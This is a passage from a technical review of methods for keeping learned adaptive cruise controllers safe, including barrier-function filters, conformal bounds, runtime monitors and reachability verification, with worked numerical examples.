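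This risk matters most when another car cuts in, because the gap becomes too short at once even if no collision is near. Althoff and colleagues therefore give the ego car a set time to restore the safe distance. They assume that the other car brakes at no more than 2 m/s² during that time. The ego car first looks for a comfortable solution and drops the comfort limits if it finds none. If a collision is unavoidable under this assumption, the ego car brakes fully to reduce the impact.

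The weaker assumption leaves a gap in the guarantee. A driver who cuts in and then brakes at 8 m/s² can cause a crash that immediate full braking might have avoided. That risk is the tradeoff for putting the traffic behind in less danger.

### Correcting individual commands

Sarwar and colleagues leave the controller in charge but edit its commands with a program called an enforcer, which can delay a command, suppress it or insert a new one. The enforcer uses a hybrid automaton, a model made up of driving modes, each with its own equations of motion and conditions. Besides the 100 m gap for accelerating, the automaton requires a gap above 70 m for cruising. Once a second, the enforcer reads the gap and the speed and predicts the motion until the next reading. If a mode's condition would fail before that reading, the enforcer changes the mode at the moment the condition would fail.

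In the example, the ego car starts at 10 m/s, 95 m behind a lead car that holds 13.89 m/s, so the gap grows at first.

| Time | Controller's command | Gap | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | Accelerate | 98.9 m | Holds the command back |
| 1.29 s | None | 100.0 m | Releases the delayed acceleration |
| 5.22 s | None | 100.0 m | Inserts a command to cruise, at 19.4 m/s |
| 9.00 s | Accelerate | 79.2 m | Suppresses the command |
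| 10.67 s | None | 70.0 m | Inserts a deceleration of 1 m/s² |
| 15.00 s | None | 55.6 m | None; the run ends |

The enforcer leaves the acceleration commands at 2 and 3 seconds unchanged because the gap is still above 100 m. At the end, the ego car is only 1.2 m/s faster than the lead car and still slowing down, so the gap would shrink by less than one more metre.

The required gap was 10 m, so the car finished with 45 m more than it needed. If the lead car is certain to hold its speed, most of the intervention was unnecessary, because an ego car at 19.4 m/s could have waited until the gap was 15 m and then braked at 3 m/s².

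The large thresholds make more sense if the lead car might brake. Sarwar and colleagues derive them from a curve of permitted speeds,

v_e² = v_l² + 2·6·(d − 10)

This is the braking-distance rule with a 10 m buffer, for two cars braking at 6 m/s². But the ego car in the example can brake at no more than 3 m/s². When the enforcer started to slow the ego car, the car had 70 m and would have needed 60.5 m to stay 10 m clear of a lead car braking at 8 m/s². If the lead driver braked just after a reading, however, the braking could go unnoticed for up to a second, which would raise the required distance to about 80 m. The run therefore does not show that the enforcer could handle a braking lead car.

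The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average, less than half a percent of the one-second step. The measurements were exact, and the faulty controller followed a script instead of using a neural network.

The study's test for whether an enforcer can exist has a flaw. It requires that in every permitted state, some action leads immediately to another permitted state. But the automaton always allows the car to continue as before, which leaves the state unchanged at that instant, so every property passes. The test would accept a state in which the car is 11 m behind the lead car and closing at 20 m/s, although the car needs 67 m to match speeds when braking at 3 m/s². The test should instead require the permitted states to form a controlled invariant set, meaning that from any state in the set, the car can always act to stay within it.

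### Control barrier functions

The enforcer chooses from a short list of commands. A safety filter can instead lower the acceleration by just as much as safety requires. It often does this with a control barrier function b, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. The filter accepts only commands for which

b' ≥ −κ·b

where κ is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from danger, b may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. A car that starts with a positive b therefore keeps it positive.

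*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) builds a barrier from the "half the speedometer" rule, by which the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. This equals a time gap of 1.8 seconds:

b = d − 1.8·v_e

If the car delivers the commanded acceleration u without lag, b changes at the rate v_l − v_e − 1.8·u. Inserting this into the inequality gives an upper limit on the command:

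u ≤ (v_l − v_e + κ·b)/1.8

If an ego car at 30 m/s is 60 m behind a lead car at 25 m/s, b is 6 m. With κ = 0.1 per second, the filter requires braking of at least 2.4 m/s². With κ = 0.5 it requires at least 1.1 m/s², and with κ = 1 it still allows the car to accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s². A smaller κ makes the filter intervene earlier, perhaps unnecessarily, while a larger κ makes it intervene later and more abruptly.

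To change the network's command u_n as little as possible, the filter solves a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints:

minimise (u − u_n)²

subject to the upper limit on u

When there is only one command, the filter's solution is the smaller of u_n and the limit. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) prove in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* that the filtered command changes continuously with the state if the original controller's command does. The filter therefore avoids the sudden jumps that cause chattering in a switched design.

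### When the brakes are too weak for the filter

The quadratic program has no solution if the limit on u requires harder braking than the car can deliver. Suppose the ego car drives at 30 m/s, 54 m behind a lead car at 20 m/s. The barrier is zero, and the filter requires braking of 5.6 m/s². An ego car that can brake at only 3 m/s² cannot meet this requirement. At the edge of the safe region, it can do so only for closing speeds up to 1.8 s × 3 m/s² = 5.4 m/s.

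*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) simulated cruise control with limited braking behind a slowing lead car, using the minimum distance as one of its barriers. Whether the program had a solution depended heavily on parameters such as κ. In that simulation, adjusting these parameters during the drive kept the program solvable and the car safe.

A more reliable remedy is to build the braking limit into the barrier by using the distance to spare, b = m. If the lead car may be braking at β_l at any moment, the inequality becomes

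u ≤ β_e·(κ·b/v_e − 1)

As long as b is not negative, the right-hand side never falls below −β_e, so full braking satisfies the inequality and the program has a solution.

The drawback is early braking. To hold 30 m/s with κ = 0.5, the ego car needs 60 m beyond the 93.75 m that the braking-distance rule requires. With κ = 10, it needs only 3 m extra, the same as in the switching test with 0.1-second steps.

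Knowing the lead car's acceleration would also avoid much of this braking. At a gap of 100 m, with both cars at 30 m/s and κ = 0.5, the filter requires 2.7 m/s² of braking if the lead car might already be braking at 8 m/s². If the filter receives data showing that the lead car is holding its speed, it allows the ego car to accelerate at 0.3 m/s². The interval observers in the cruise-control simulations could not provide this information.

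Another way to keep the program solvable is to permit violations and penalise them. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, add a slack variable ν to the inequality:

b' ≥ −κ·b − ν

The program adds a multiple of ν² to the quantity it minimises, so it uses slack only when it has to. A step that uses slack doesn't guarantee safety by itself. Chang and colleagues therefore count the steps in a sliding window that fail to provide a set safety margin, and the car switches to a more cautious filter when there are too many. The remaining steps must provide enough margin to offset the bad ones. For example, with κ = 1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a window of 20 steps may contain two bad ones if each exceeds the limit by at most 3.8 times the margin that a good step provides.

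They tested the method in simulations of a car and pedestrians rather than car-following. In the hardest case, where the pedestrian's position was uncertain by 5 m, 94 to 96% of 300 runs ended without a collision. They also note that switching filters cannot help a car that has already left the safe region and lacks the braking power to return.

### Computing the safe states while driving

The formula for m is simple because it assumes constant braking rates and ignores the actuators. For more detailed models, a computer can find the largest controlled invariant set by dividing the states into a grid and starting with every cell that satisfies the safety property. It then removes each cell from which no command can keep the car within the remaining cells, and repeats this until no more cells are removed. *Correct-by-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) used repeated set calculations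 to build controllers that provably meet requirements drawn from cruise-control standards.

The obstacle is the size of the grid, since a thousand values each for the gap and the two speeds give a billion cells. Because a larger gap is never less safe, Sonmez and colleagues store only the smallest safe gap for each pair of speeds, which reduces the billion cells to a million numbers. A binary search finds each new value in about ten checks, and a graphics processor can update all the pairs at once.

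| Cruise-control model | Grid cells | Time with the new method | Time with the improved older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap and two speeds | 10⁹ | 0.017 s | 126 s |
| Gap and two speeds | 10¹⁴ | 7.9 s | More than 20 minutes or out of memory |
| With two actuator states | 10⁹ | 0.14 s | 410 s |
| With two actuator states | 10¹¹ | 4.9 s | More than 20 minutes or out of memory |

These speeds would let a car recompute its safe states when the road gets wet or the car's load changes. But the tests ran on a powerful desktop graphics card with 32 GB of memory, and car computers may be much slower. Engineers could also compute tables for several road conditions in advance and let the car choose between them, if it can recognise the condition.

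The result is a set of states rather than a controller. This is a small problem for car-following, because full braking keeps the ego car in the set whenever any command does. A filter can accept the network's command if the worst possible next state is still in the set, and brake otherwise.

Sonmez and colleagues demonstrated live recomputation on a left turn across oncoming traffic, not on cruise control. Each update of a 10¹⁰-cell grid took 62 to 77 milliseconds on average, within the 100-millisecond control step. Their controller penalised states outside the set but did not forbid them, so it had no formal safety guarantee.

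### Tests with drivers and full-size trucks

Althoff and colleagues tested their switched controller in traffic simulations and with 31 people in a BMW driving simulator, but not in a real car. In the traffic simulations, each decision took less than 0.01 seconds with up to eight vehicles in sensor range. The participants steered while either the switched controller or a conventional cruise controller handled speed in five situations, including a lead car that braked to a standstill, two cut-ins and the end of a traffic jam.

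When a faster car cut in smoothly, 25 of the 31 participants thought the conventional system braked needlessly or too sharply, and only one thought so of the new system. The comparison favours the new system, because the conventional one had no special treatment for cut-ins. The new system also did better when a slower car cut in aggressively, averaging 0.35 against 0.61, where 0 means no and 1 means yes. The published standard deviations for these two averages are too large for yes-or-no answers, so the figures may contain an error.

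Most ratings of the following distance were close to "appropriate", even though the controller allows for the worst case, because its fallback brakes hard, at 10 m/s². The lead car is assumed to brake at up to 10.5 m/s², so with both cars at 30 m/s, their stopping distances differ by only 2.1 m, or 5.8 m with the correction for brake errors. The gradual start of braking and the control step add to this, but the total is far below the 93.75 m that a gentle fallback needs.

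Late, hard braking can be safe and still frighten people. At the end of the traffic jam, 23 of the 31 participants wanted to intervene with the new system, and 24 with the conventional one. Participants rated both systems' braking as late or very late. A driver who brakes out of fear overrides the system, so a proof of safety may be of little use if people do not trust the manoeuvre it relies on.

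Alan and colleagues tested a barrier-based safety filter on a full-size truck without a trailer. The truck followed a lead vehicle, with both travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h). At that speed the truck had to stay at least 21.5 m behind, and this minimum distance changed as the speeds changed. The lead vehicle then braked hard. To make the runs comparable, the researchers sent the controller a recording of one braking manoeuvre and used a physical lead vehicle only to make the scene visible.

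The filter kept the required distance in simulation but repeatedly failed to do so on the real truck. The truck's brakes responded with a delay, and its actual acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². The formal proof was correct for a model that did not include the braking delay.

The researchers then made the filter demand extra braking. At 16 m/s, the extra amount in m/s² is

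1.58/(ε·e^(λ·b))

where ε and λ are settings and b is the distance to spare in metres. With λ = 0, the extra braking is the same at every distance. With λ above zero, it fades as the gap grows. They tried nine combinations with three runs each, and five kept the required distance. The table shows five of the nine.

| ε | λ | Extra braking at b = 0 | Lowest b in the tests | Lowest b the theory guarantees | Increase in normal following distance |
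|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 m/s² | 22.1 m | −40.5 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 m/s² | 1.0 m | −202.5 m | 4.7 m |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 m/s² | −0.5 m | −253.1 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 m/s² | 0.4 m | −4.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 m/s² | −1.3 m | −3.8 m | 2.2 m |

A negative b means the truck came closer than the rule allows, though not necessarily that it hit anything. The most cautious setting doubled the normal following distance of 25 m. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the truck kept the required distance with only 4.7 m of extra following distance.

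No setting was proven to keep b positive. The theory only limited how far b could fall below zero, and of the settings in the last two rows, the one with the better guarantee performed worse on the truck. This can happen because the theory covers any disturbance of up to 4.5 m/s², while the tests included only one brake delay and one braking manoeuvre. The evidence for each successful setting is therefore limited to three runs, and it could still fail in a harder stop or with slower brakes.

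In a second truck study, *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks*, Alan, He and colleagues (2022) combined an energy-saving controller with a safety controller and always applied the lower of the two acceleration commands. They report energy-efficient driving without safety violations, both on a test track and on a public highway among ordinary drivers.

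The safety controller in that study was a hand-written formula that had performed well in earlier experiments. The researchers did not specify the critical distance it was supposed to guarantee. Taking the lower command keeps the truck from accelerating more than the safety controller allows, but the result is only as safe as that controller. Both truck studies tested their filters on real brakes, but not against the errors of a learned controller, because neither used a neural network to drive.

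## What if sensor errors and the lead car's behaviour have no known limits?

The bounds described so far are sound only if engineers know how wrong a sensor can be and how hard the lead driver can brake. A radar's data sheet gives a starting point for estimating its error, but a neural network that processes camera images has no comparable figure, because it can misjudge a distance by any amount or miss a vehicle entirely.

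Training a network does not establish a limit on its errors. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error as the probability of a wrong answer on an input drawn at random from the conditions of use. Better training and a better network design reduce this probability but cannot eliminate it if the data are ambiguous. A low probability also does not limit how large a single error can be. Formal verification could in principle cover every input, but existing methods work only for small networks or for changes to a few input values, and a camera image has a great many.

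Under the braking-distance rule, each metre of error in the measured gap d becomes a metre of error in the distance to spare, which determines the braking decision. In the earlier example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and the required gap is 93.75 m. Suppose the camera reports a gap of 95 m when the true gap is 85 m. The monitor computes 1.25 m to spare, but the car is 8.75 m short. If the lead driver now brakes fully, the ego car hits the lead car at 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), even when the ego car responds at once.

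A missed vehicle is worse, because there is no reading to bound. If the network first detects a stationary car at 100 m, an ego car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² hits it at 17 m/s (62 km/h).

### Turning past errors into a bound

Conformal prediction replaces the unknown limit with one that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers record nine drives, note the camera's largest overestimate of the gap on each, and find that the highest of the nine is 2.3 m. On a tenth drive of the same kind, the largest overestimate is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so there is a 90% probability that it is no more than 2.3 m. The monitor can subtract 2.3 m from every gap reading and check the safety property against the result.

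In general, engineers sort N past errors and take the one at position

(N + 1)·(1 − δ), rounded up

where δ is the failure probability they are willing to accept. With nine drives and δ = 0.2, this is the eighth error, 1.4 m. With δ = 0.05, it would be the tenth, which does not exist, so nine drives give no bound at all at the 95% level. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, give the minimum number of calibration samples as (1 − δ)/δ. That is 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

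The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. But the 90% is an average over all the sets of nine drives the engineers might have recorded, and the coverage from any one set can be lower. There is a 13% chance that a bound based on nine drives covers less than 80% of future drives. With 999 drives, the true coverage would nearly always lie between 88% and 92%.

### How driving breaks the assumption

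The ranking argument requires the past errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors in consecutive camera images are not exchangeable, because an error in one image tends to persist in the next. Nine images from the same second of driving contain little more information than one. Hsu and Tsukamoto avoid this problem by treating each run as a single sample and recording only its largest error, as in the example above.

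A change in conditions also breaks exchangeability. Errors measured on nine sunny drives don't show how large the errors will be in fog. In Miao and colleagues' simulations, learned perception was safe only in clear weather, so a bound calibrated there would not have been guaranteed to hold in the other settings.

Applying the bound can also change how the car drives. A car that subtracts 2.3 m from every distance reading follows farther back, where its camera may make different errors from those in the calibration drives. Engineers would have to record new drives with the corrected controller to check whether the bound still holds.

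One remedy is to give more weight to past drives that resemble the present one. How much the guarantee then weakens depends on the difference between the distributions of past and present drives, and engineers seldom know that difference.

Another remedy is to adjust the bound during the drive. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use adaptive conformal prediction, which updates the accepted failure probability after every prediction:

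δ_next = δ_now + 0.005·(0.1 − e)

Here e is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not. Each miss lowers δ by 0.0045, which widens the next bound, while each success raises δ by 0.0005. The two effects balance when one prediction in ten is a miss. The method works for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate. Starting from δ = 0.1, the rule allows 23 misses in a row before the bound becomes infinitely wide. At ten predictions a second, that takes 2.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s covers 69 m. The bounds can therefore average a 10% miss rate over a long journey and still fail completely when the lead driver brakes.

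### Two statistical filters for cruise control

Hsu and Tsukamoto use conformal prediction to correct a safety filter that relies on a learned model of the car. Their model is a regression without a squared-speed term, although the simulated car's air resistance has one, so it inevitably makes errors. The barrier function b = d − v_e requires a time gap of one second. The corrected filter adds a margin to the ordinary barrier condition:

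b' ≥ −κ·b + √2·q

where q is the conformal bound on the model's error over a five-second run. The factor √2 comes from the way errors in the gap and the speed combine in b. For q = 0.102 and κ = 2, the extra term is 0.14. It lowers the permitted acceleration by 0.14 m/s² and amounts to a buffer of about 7 cm when the car follows steadily.

With this small correction, the filter kept b from falling below zero in 30 simulated runs of five seconds, while the uncorrected filter did not keep the car safe. Thirty successful runs are a weak test of the guaranteed 95% probability, because even with a true failure rate of one in 20, all 30 would succeed about a fifth of the time. The lead car also held a constant 15 m/s, so the bound covered errors in the ego car's model but not uncertainty about the lead driver.

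*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* deals with the lead driver instead. Its barrier function combines the gap and the speed difference:

b = 2·(d − 20) + v_l − v_e

The filter has to allow for braking by the lead car in the next step. The paper draws 10,000 samples of the lead car's acceleration and computes a conformal bound from them, whereas a worst-case design would assume braking at 8 m/s², the hardest possible in the simulation. The samples come from a Laplace distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, cut off at −8 m/s². The filter receives the samples but not the distribution or the cut-off.

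The target is to stay safe for ten steps of 0.01 seconds with a probability of at least 80%. This requires each step to succeed with a probability of about 97.8%. Because the car keeps using the same 10,000 samples, the paper raises the required level to 99.2% to allow for an unlucky set. The guarantee then holds for at least 85% of the sample sets that engineers could draw. On average, the filter then assumes braking of 2.10 m/s², which lets the ego car accelerate by 5.90 m/s² more than the worst-case design would.

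| | Learned model of the ego car | Lead car's acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration samples | Not stated; at least 19 needed | 10,000 |
| Guaranteed probability of staying safe | 95% | 80%, with 85% confidence in the sample set |
| Horizon | 5 s | 0.1 s |
| Test | 30 runs of 5 s | 10,000 runs of 10 s |
| Result | No violation reported with the corrected filter | 9,997 runs met the 80% target |

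In 99.97% of runs, at least 80% of the ten-step windows that began safely also stayed safe. That was the target, so a run could meet it and still contain many violations. Without the allowance for unlucky sample sets, the assumed braking fell to 1.56 m/s² and only 52% of runs met the target. This is about what one would expect, since a bound that is right on average is too small for roughly half of the sample sets.

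The independence assumption is a more serious limitation. The simulation draws a new acceleration every hundredth of a second, regardless of the previous one, so braking and accelerating almost cancel out. After ten seconds, the lead car's speed has typically changed by only about 0.2 m/s. A real driver who brakes hard keeps braking for seconds, but in the simulation the probability that the lead car brakes harder than 2.10 m/s² for even one second is around 1 in 10²¹².

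The simulated runs began with both cars at 20 m/s, 20 m apart, and limited the ego car's braking to 2.9 m/s². If the lead car braked to a stop at 8 m/s² from there, the ego car would hit the stationary car at about 11.6 m/s (42 km/h), even if it immediately braked at its limit. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not directly cover accelerations that depend on one another or whose distribution changes. Using whole braking manoeuvres as samples, as Hsu and Tsukamoto use whole runs, would preserve the dependence within each manoeuvre, but each sample would take much longer to collect.

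### Unfamiliar inputs and forecasts of danger

Many monitors for learned components check for inputs that differ from the training data. One design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction triggers an alarm.

An unfamiliar input need not be dangerous, however. Lin and colleagues showed this with a standard control problem in which a neural network balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained the network in one setting, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, running 100 simulations for each setting. In many of the changed settings, the motion was very unlike anything in training, yet the pole stayed upright with plenty of margin. Changing the pole's mass did little harm on average, but stronger gravity and a certain range of pole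 lengths made the network perform worse. A monitor that raised an alarm for every unfamiliar state would have treated all these changes alike.

The same applies to mistakes in perception. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. They propose forecasting the quantity that defines safety. For cruise control, this could be the required gap minus the actual gap, which becomes positive when the car is too close. A network predicts a range of future values from the quantity's recent values, the learned component's recent outputs and conditions such as the weather. The monitor raises an alarm if a pessimistic value from that range crosses the limit.

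Sharifi and colleagues tested the idea on a lane-keeping system and on an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline while taxiing. In many of the 1,996 taxiing simulations, the learned component followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one. The component's outputs could look steady while the aircraft was outside its limit. Of four forecasting networks, the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately, with acceptable delay and computing needs.

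Lin and colleagues combine forecasting with adaptive conformal prediction. A network predicts the next five states from the last five. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted distance to an obstacle, minus the conformal bound, falls below the minimum. They tested the monitor on a small model car that drives around a square of corridors with lidar and on a simulated race car in traffic. In the table, the number before the slash is the share of violations the monitor predicted, and the number after is the share of alarms that were correct.

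| Test | Forecast alone | With adaptive bound | With adaptive bound and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model car, familiar conditions | 40% / 93% | 90% / 56% | Not needed |
| Model car, five of 21 lidar rays missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Model car, strong lidar noise | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Race car, five other cars instead of one | 82% / 71% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

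The bound detects more violations but also causes more false alarms. When lidar rays were missing, it helped little until the researchers retrained the forecasting network on examples from the new conditions. A car driving in fog for the first time has no such examples. Even after retraining, about four in ten alarms in the race-car test were false, which would be hard to accept if each alarm made the car brake.

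These forecasts also assume that the monitor knows exactly where the car and the obstacles are. If the camera misses the lead car and the monitor has no other source, the monitor forecasts a safe drive on an empty road. Sharifi and colleagues' monitor likewise needs recent values of the true safety quantity, which can come from satellite positioning in the taxiing example. A cruise controller would need an independent radar to supply them. Flagging unfamiliar images is therefore still useful, because it can give a warning when the camera is the only source, although the warning doesn't show whether the car is in danger.

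### Evidence against a learned safety certificate

Engineers sometimes train a network to compute a barrier certificate B, which serves as the safety proof. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. Low values of B mean safety, the opposite of the barrier function b. If both conditions hold everywhere, a drive that starts at B = 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of ever becoming unsafe. But a certificate learned from data may be wrong in some states, or may become wrong when the road or the brakes change.

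Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, check the certificate during the drive by placing imaginary bets against it. The monitor starts with a stake of M = 1 and updates it at every step:

M_next = M·(1 + λ·ΔB)

ΔB is the latest change in B, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor must choose λ before it observes that change, and it keeps λ at or below 1/B so that M cannot become negative. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so nobody can expect to win by betting that it will. The probability that M ever reaches 1/α during the drive is then at most α. With α = 5%, the alarm sounds at M = 20. The guarantee is "anytime-valid", meaning it holds even though the monitor checks M at every step and can stop at any of them.

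The 5% limits the chance of a false alarm on a drive when the certificate is valid. It does not mean that 95% of alarms are correct, and it sets no minimum for the share of faulty certificates that the monitor detects. Because M returns to 1 at the start of each drive, the limit applies to each drive separately. A driver who makes two trips a day could have about three false alarms a month. To keep the total risk over 1,000 trips at 5%, engineers could divide α by 1,000, but M would then have to reach 20,000 and the monitor would react much later.

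The alarm also does not predict danger. Suppose a drive starts at B = 0.1 and B rises without interruption to 1 at the edge of the safe region. Because λ cannot exceed 1/B, M can grow at most tenfold, which is too little to reach the alarm threshold of 20. The test is meant to detect a wrong certificate, and a single failure is not strong evidence of one because the certificate allowed a 10% chance of failure.

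Cao and colleagues also tested invalid certificates. In one system, they added noise that made a valid certificate invalid. Of a million runs, 47% raised an alarm, but none became unsafe. In another system with a faulty certificate, stopping at the alarm reduced the share of unsafe runs from 43% to 23%. For valid certificates, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% with the standard threshold, well below the 5% limit.

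They also tested the monitor on a robot arm with deliberate faults. They lowered the alarm threshold early in each run to catch problems sooner, which weakened the guarantee against false alarms. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted space in 83 of 180 runs. When alarms stopped the arm, that number fell to 19. In some of those 19 runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

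No test involved cruise control, where hard braking could be over just as quickly. At ten steps a second, a lead car braking at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s stops in 38 steps. The method seems better suited to problems that build up over a whole drive, such as brakes that respond more slowly than they did in training.

### Falsified speed readings

Statistical bounds assume that errors arise by chance. An attacker with access to the car's internal network can choose the errors and keep them small enough to look plausible. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* studies false readings of the ego car's speed. Many cruise controllers smooth this reading with a Kalman filter, which blends each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. The filter works well against random noise because positive and negative errors cancel out, but a lasting error in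 one direction gradually shifts the estimate, which led to a collision in the paper's simulation.

The filter, like Lan's interval observer, lets slow drift through, so the paper adds an intrusion detection system, a learned component that searches the messages on the car's network for unusual patterns. When this system reports an attack, the car overrides the controller, brakes at a rate β_e and does not release the brakes.

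The proof that this prevents a collision starts from the braking-distance rule for a stationary lead car, which has a reaction part and a braking part:

d_safe = h·v_e + v_e²/(2β_e)

The detector must report the attack in less than the assumed reaction time h, typically 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. The ego car then uses up at most the reaction part of the gap before the brakes engage. The full braking distance remains, so the car can stop in time even if the lead car is almost stationary.

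At 30 m/s, with h = 1.5 seconds and braking of 3.4 m/s², the reaction part is 45 m and the braking part is 132 m. The total is 177 m, more than three times the 52 m that the two-car model's time-gap rule requires. This is a time gap of 5.9 seconds, so the braking guarantee does not apply at ordinary following distances. A shorter distance could be enough if the proof included the lead car's speed.

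The proof also assumes that the ego car does not speed up before the detector responds, but unwanted acceleration is one of the main dangers of a false speed reading. If the car accelerated at 2 m/s² for the full 1.5-second delay, it would travel 2 m further in that time and need another 28 m to stop.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the detector is perfect. The paper cites accuracies of 97 to 99% for such systems and notes that lower accuracy makes the guarantee only probabilistic. In its simulations, the time until a crash rose markedly once accuracy exceeded about 95%, though the published curve shows only one run per setting. False alarms also matter. A detector that checked ten readings a second and wrongly flagged 1% of normal ones would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, and each one would bring the car to a stop.

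### How small would the probability have to be?

The statistical guarantees for cruise control cover fractions of a second or a few seconds, but a car drives for hours. A 95% guarantee for each five-second period would permit violations in 36 of the 720 periods in an hour. An 80% guarantee for each tenth of a second would permit violations in 7,200 of 36,000 periods. The filters may do far better than these limits, but the guarantees don't ensure it.

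None of these studies sets a target for road use. If regulators accepted one violation in 10,000 hours, someone who drove an hour a day for 50 years would experience about two on average. The permitted probability of a violation on a half-hour trip would be 1 in 20,000. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would still produce about 100 violations daily, so even this target might be too lenient if many violations led to crashes.

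For a five-second period, the target corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 7 million. Conformal prediction would then need at least 7 million independent calibration runs, which together last 10,000 hours. Without further assumptions, a bound that fails only once in a given number of hours takes at least that many hours of representative driving to calibrate. A change to the camera network or the controller could mean collecting that data again.

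Engineers need less data if they limit the statistical part of the argument to rare situations. Bensalem and colleagues relate a network's error to the probability of failure on demand, a measure from industrial safety standards of how often a system fails when it has to act. Suppose a lead car brakes hard once every ten hours, and a proof with known limits covers all other driving. A limit of one failure in 10,000 hours then allows one failure in 1,000 hard stops. A conformal bound at that level needs at least 999 recorded hard stops, which a test fleet could collect. The recordings must include the weather, roads and vehicles that the car will meet later.

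## Can a learned cruise controller be proved safe before it drives?

Before a car goes on sale, engineers can try to prove that its learned controller is safe when starting from any state in a chosen set, whereas a runtime monitor checks only one journey at a time. They can compute which states the cars would reach under the controller, or prove that a set of driving rules is safe and then check that the network never breaks them. Both methods have produced proofs, but only for small networks in simplified traffic.

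### Following every starting state at once

Closed-loop reachability analysis begins with a set of states, such as all ego speeds between 30 and 30.2 m/s, and repeats four operations:

1. Bound the network's output over the whole set, as a monitor does. Suppose the commands lie between −0.5 and 0.3 m/s².
2. Move the cars forward by one control step under every command in that range. Ignoring actuator lag, the ego speed lies between 29.95 and 30.23 m/s after 0.1 seconds.
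3. Check that no state reached during the step is unsafe, including the states between two control decisions.
4. Use the new set as the starting set for the next step.

If the computed sets never contain an unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model for all the steps covered. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the computed sets are larger than the true ones and the unsafe state may be one the car can't reach. Part of the excess comes from tracking related quantities as separate ranges. A good controller brakes harder when the gap is shorter, but separate ranges for the gap and the command also allow the shortest gap to occur with the weakest braking. Each step starts from the enlarged set left by the previous one, so the excess can grow. If every step made the set 5% too wide, it would be about 11 times its true width after 50 steps, or five seconds.

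A monitor's bounds can widen in the same way, but new sensor readings keep narrowing them. An analysis before deployment has no readings, so its tools use more precise shapes than simple ranges, or split the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each separately.

### The ARCH cruise-control benchmark

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for verification tools, with a category for systems that have neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for four tools and 12 problems. The cruise-control problem uses the two-car model and a network with five layers of 20 neurons each.

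The lead car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the ego car at 30 to 30.2 m/s, with a gap of 79 to 100 m. Neither car is accelerating at first. The lead driver then commands braking at 2 m/s², and the network outputs a new command every 0.1 seconds. The tools have to prove that the time-gap rule, d ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_e, holds for the next five seconds, where d is the gap in metres and v_e is the ego car's speed in m/s.

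All four tools succeeded. JuliaReach took 0.49 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 seconds and CORA 3.2 seconds. immrax took 0.12 seconds, but it solved a slightly different problem in which the network updates its command continuously. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar times for CORA and CROWN-Reach a year earlier, so this problem is no longer hard for these tools.

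It is also an easy problem for the controller. An ego car that ignored the lead car and held 30.2 m/s would pass, because after five seconds the gap would still be about 67 m and the rule requires only 52.3 m. The same car would break the rule less than two seconds later and crash about ten seconds after the start. A five-second proof from these starting states therefore doesn't show that the controller responds to the gap. The benchmark also fixes the lead driver's command, whereas Xiang's monitor had to allow for any command between −3 and 2 m/s².

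### From five seconds to a trip of any length

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that adaptive cruise control must be safe however long the trip lasts. Extending a five-second analysis step by step doesn't establish this, because a trip has no fixed length and the approximation errors accumulate.

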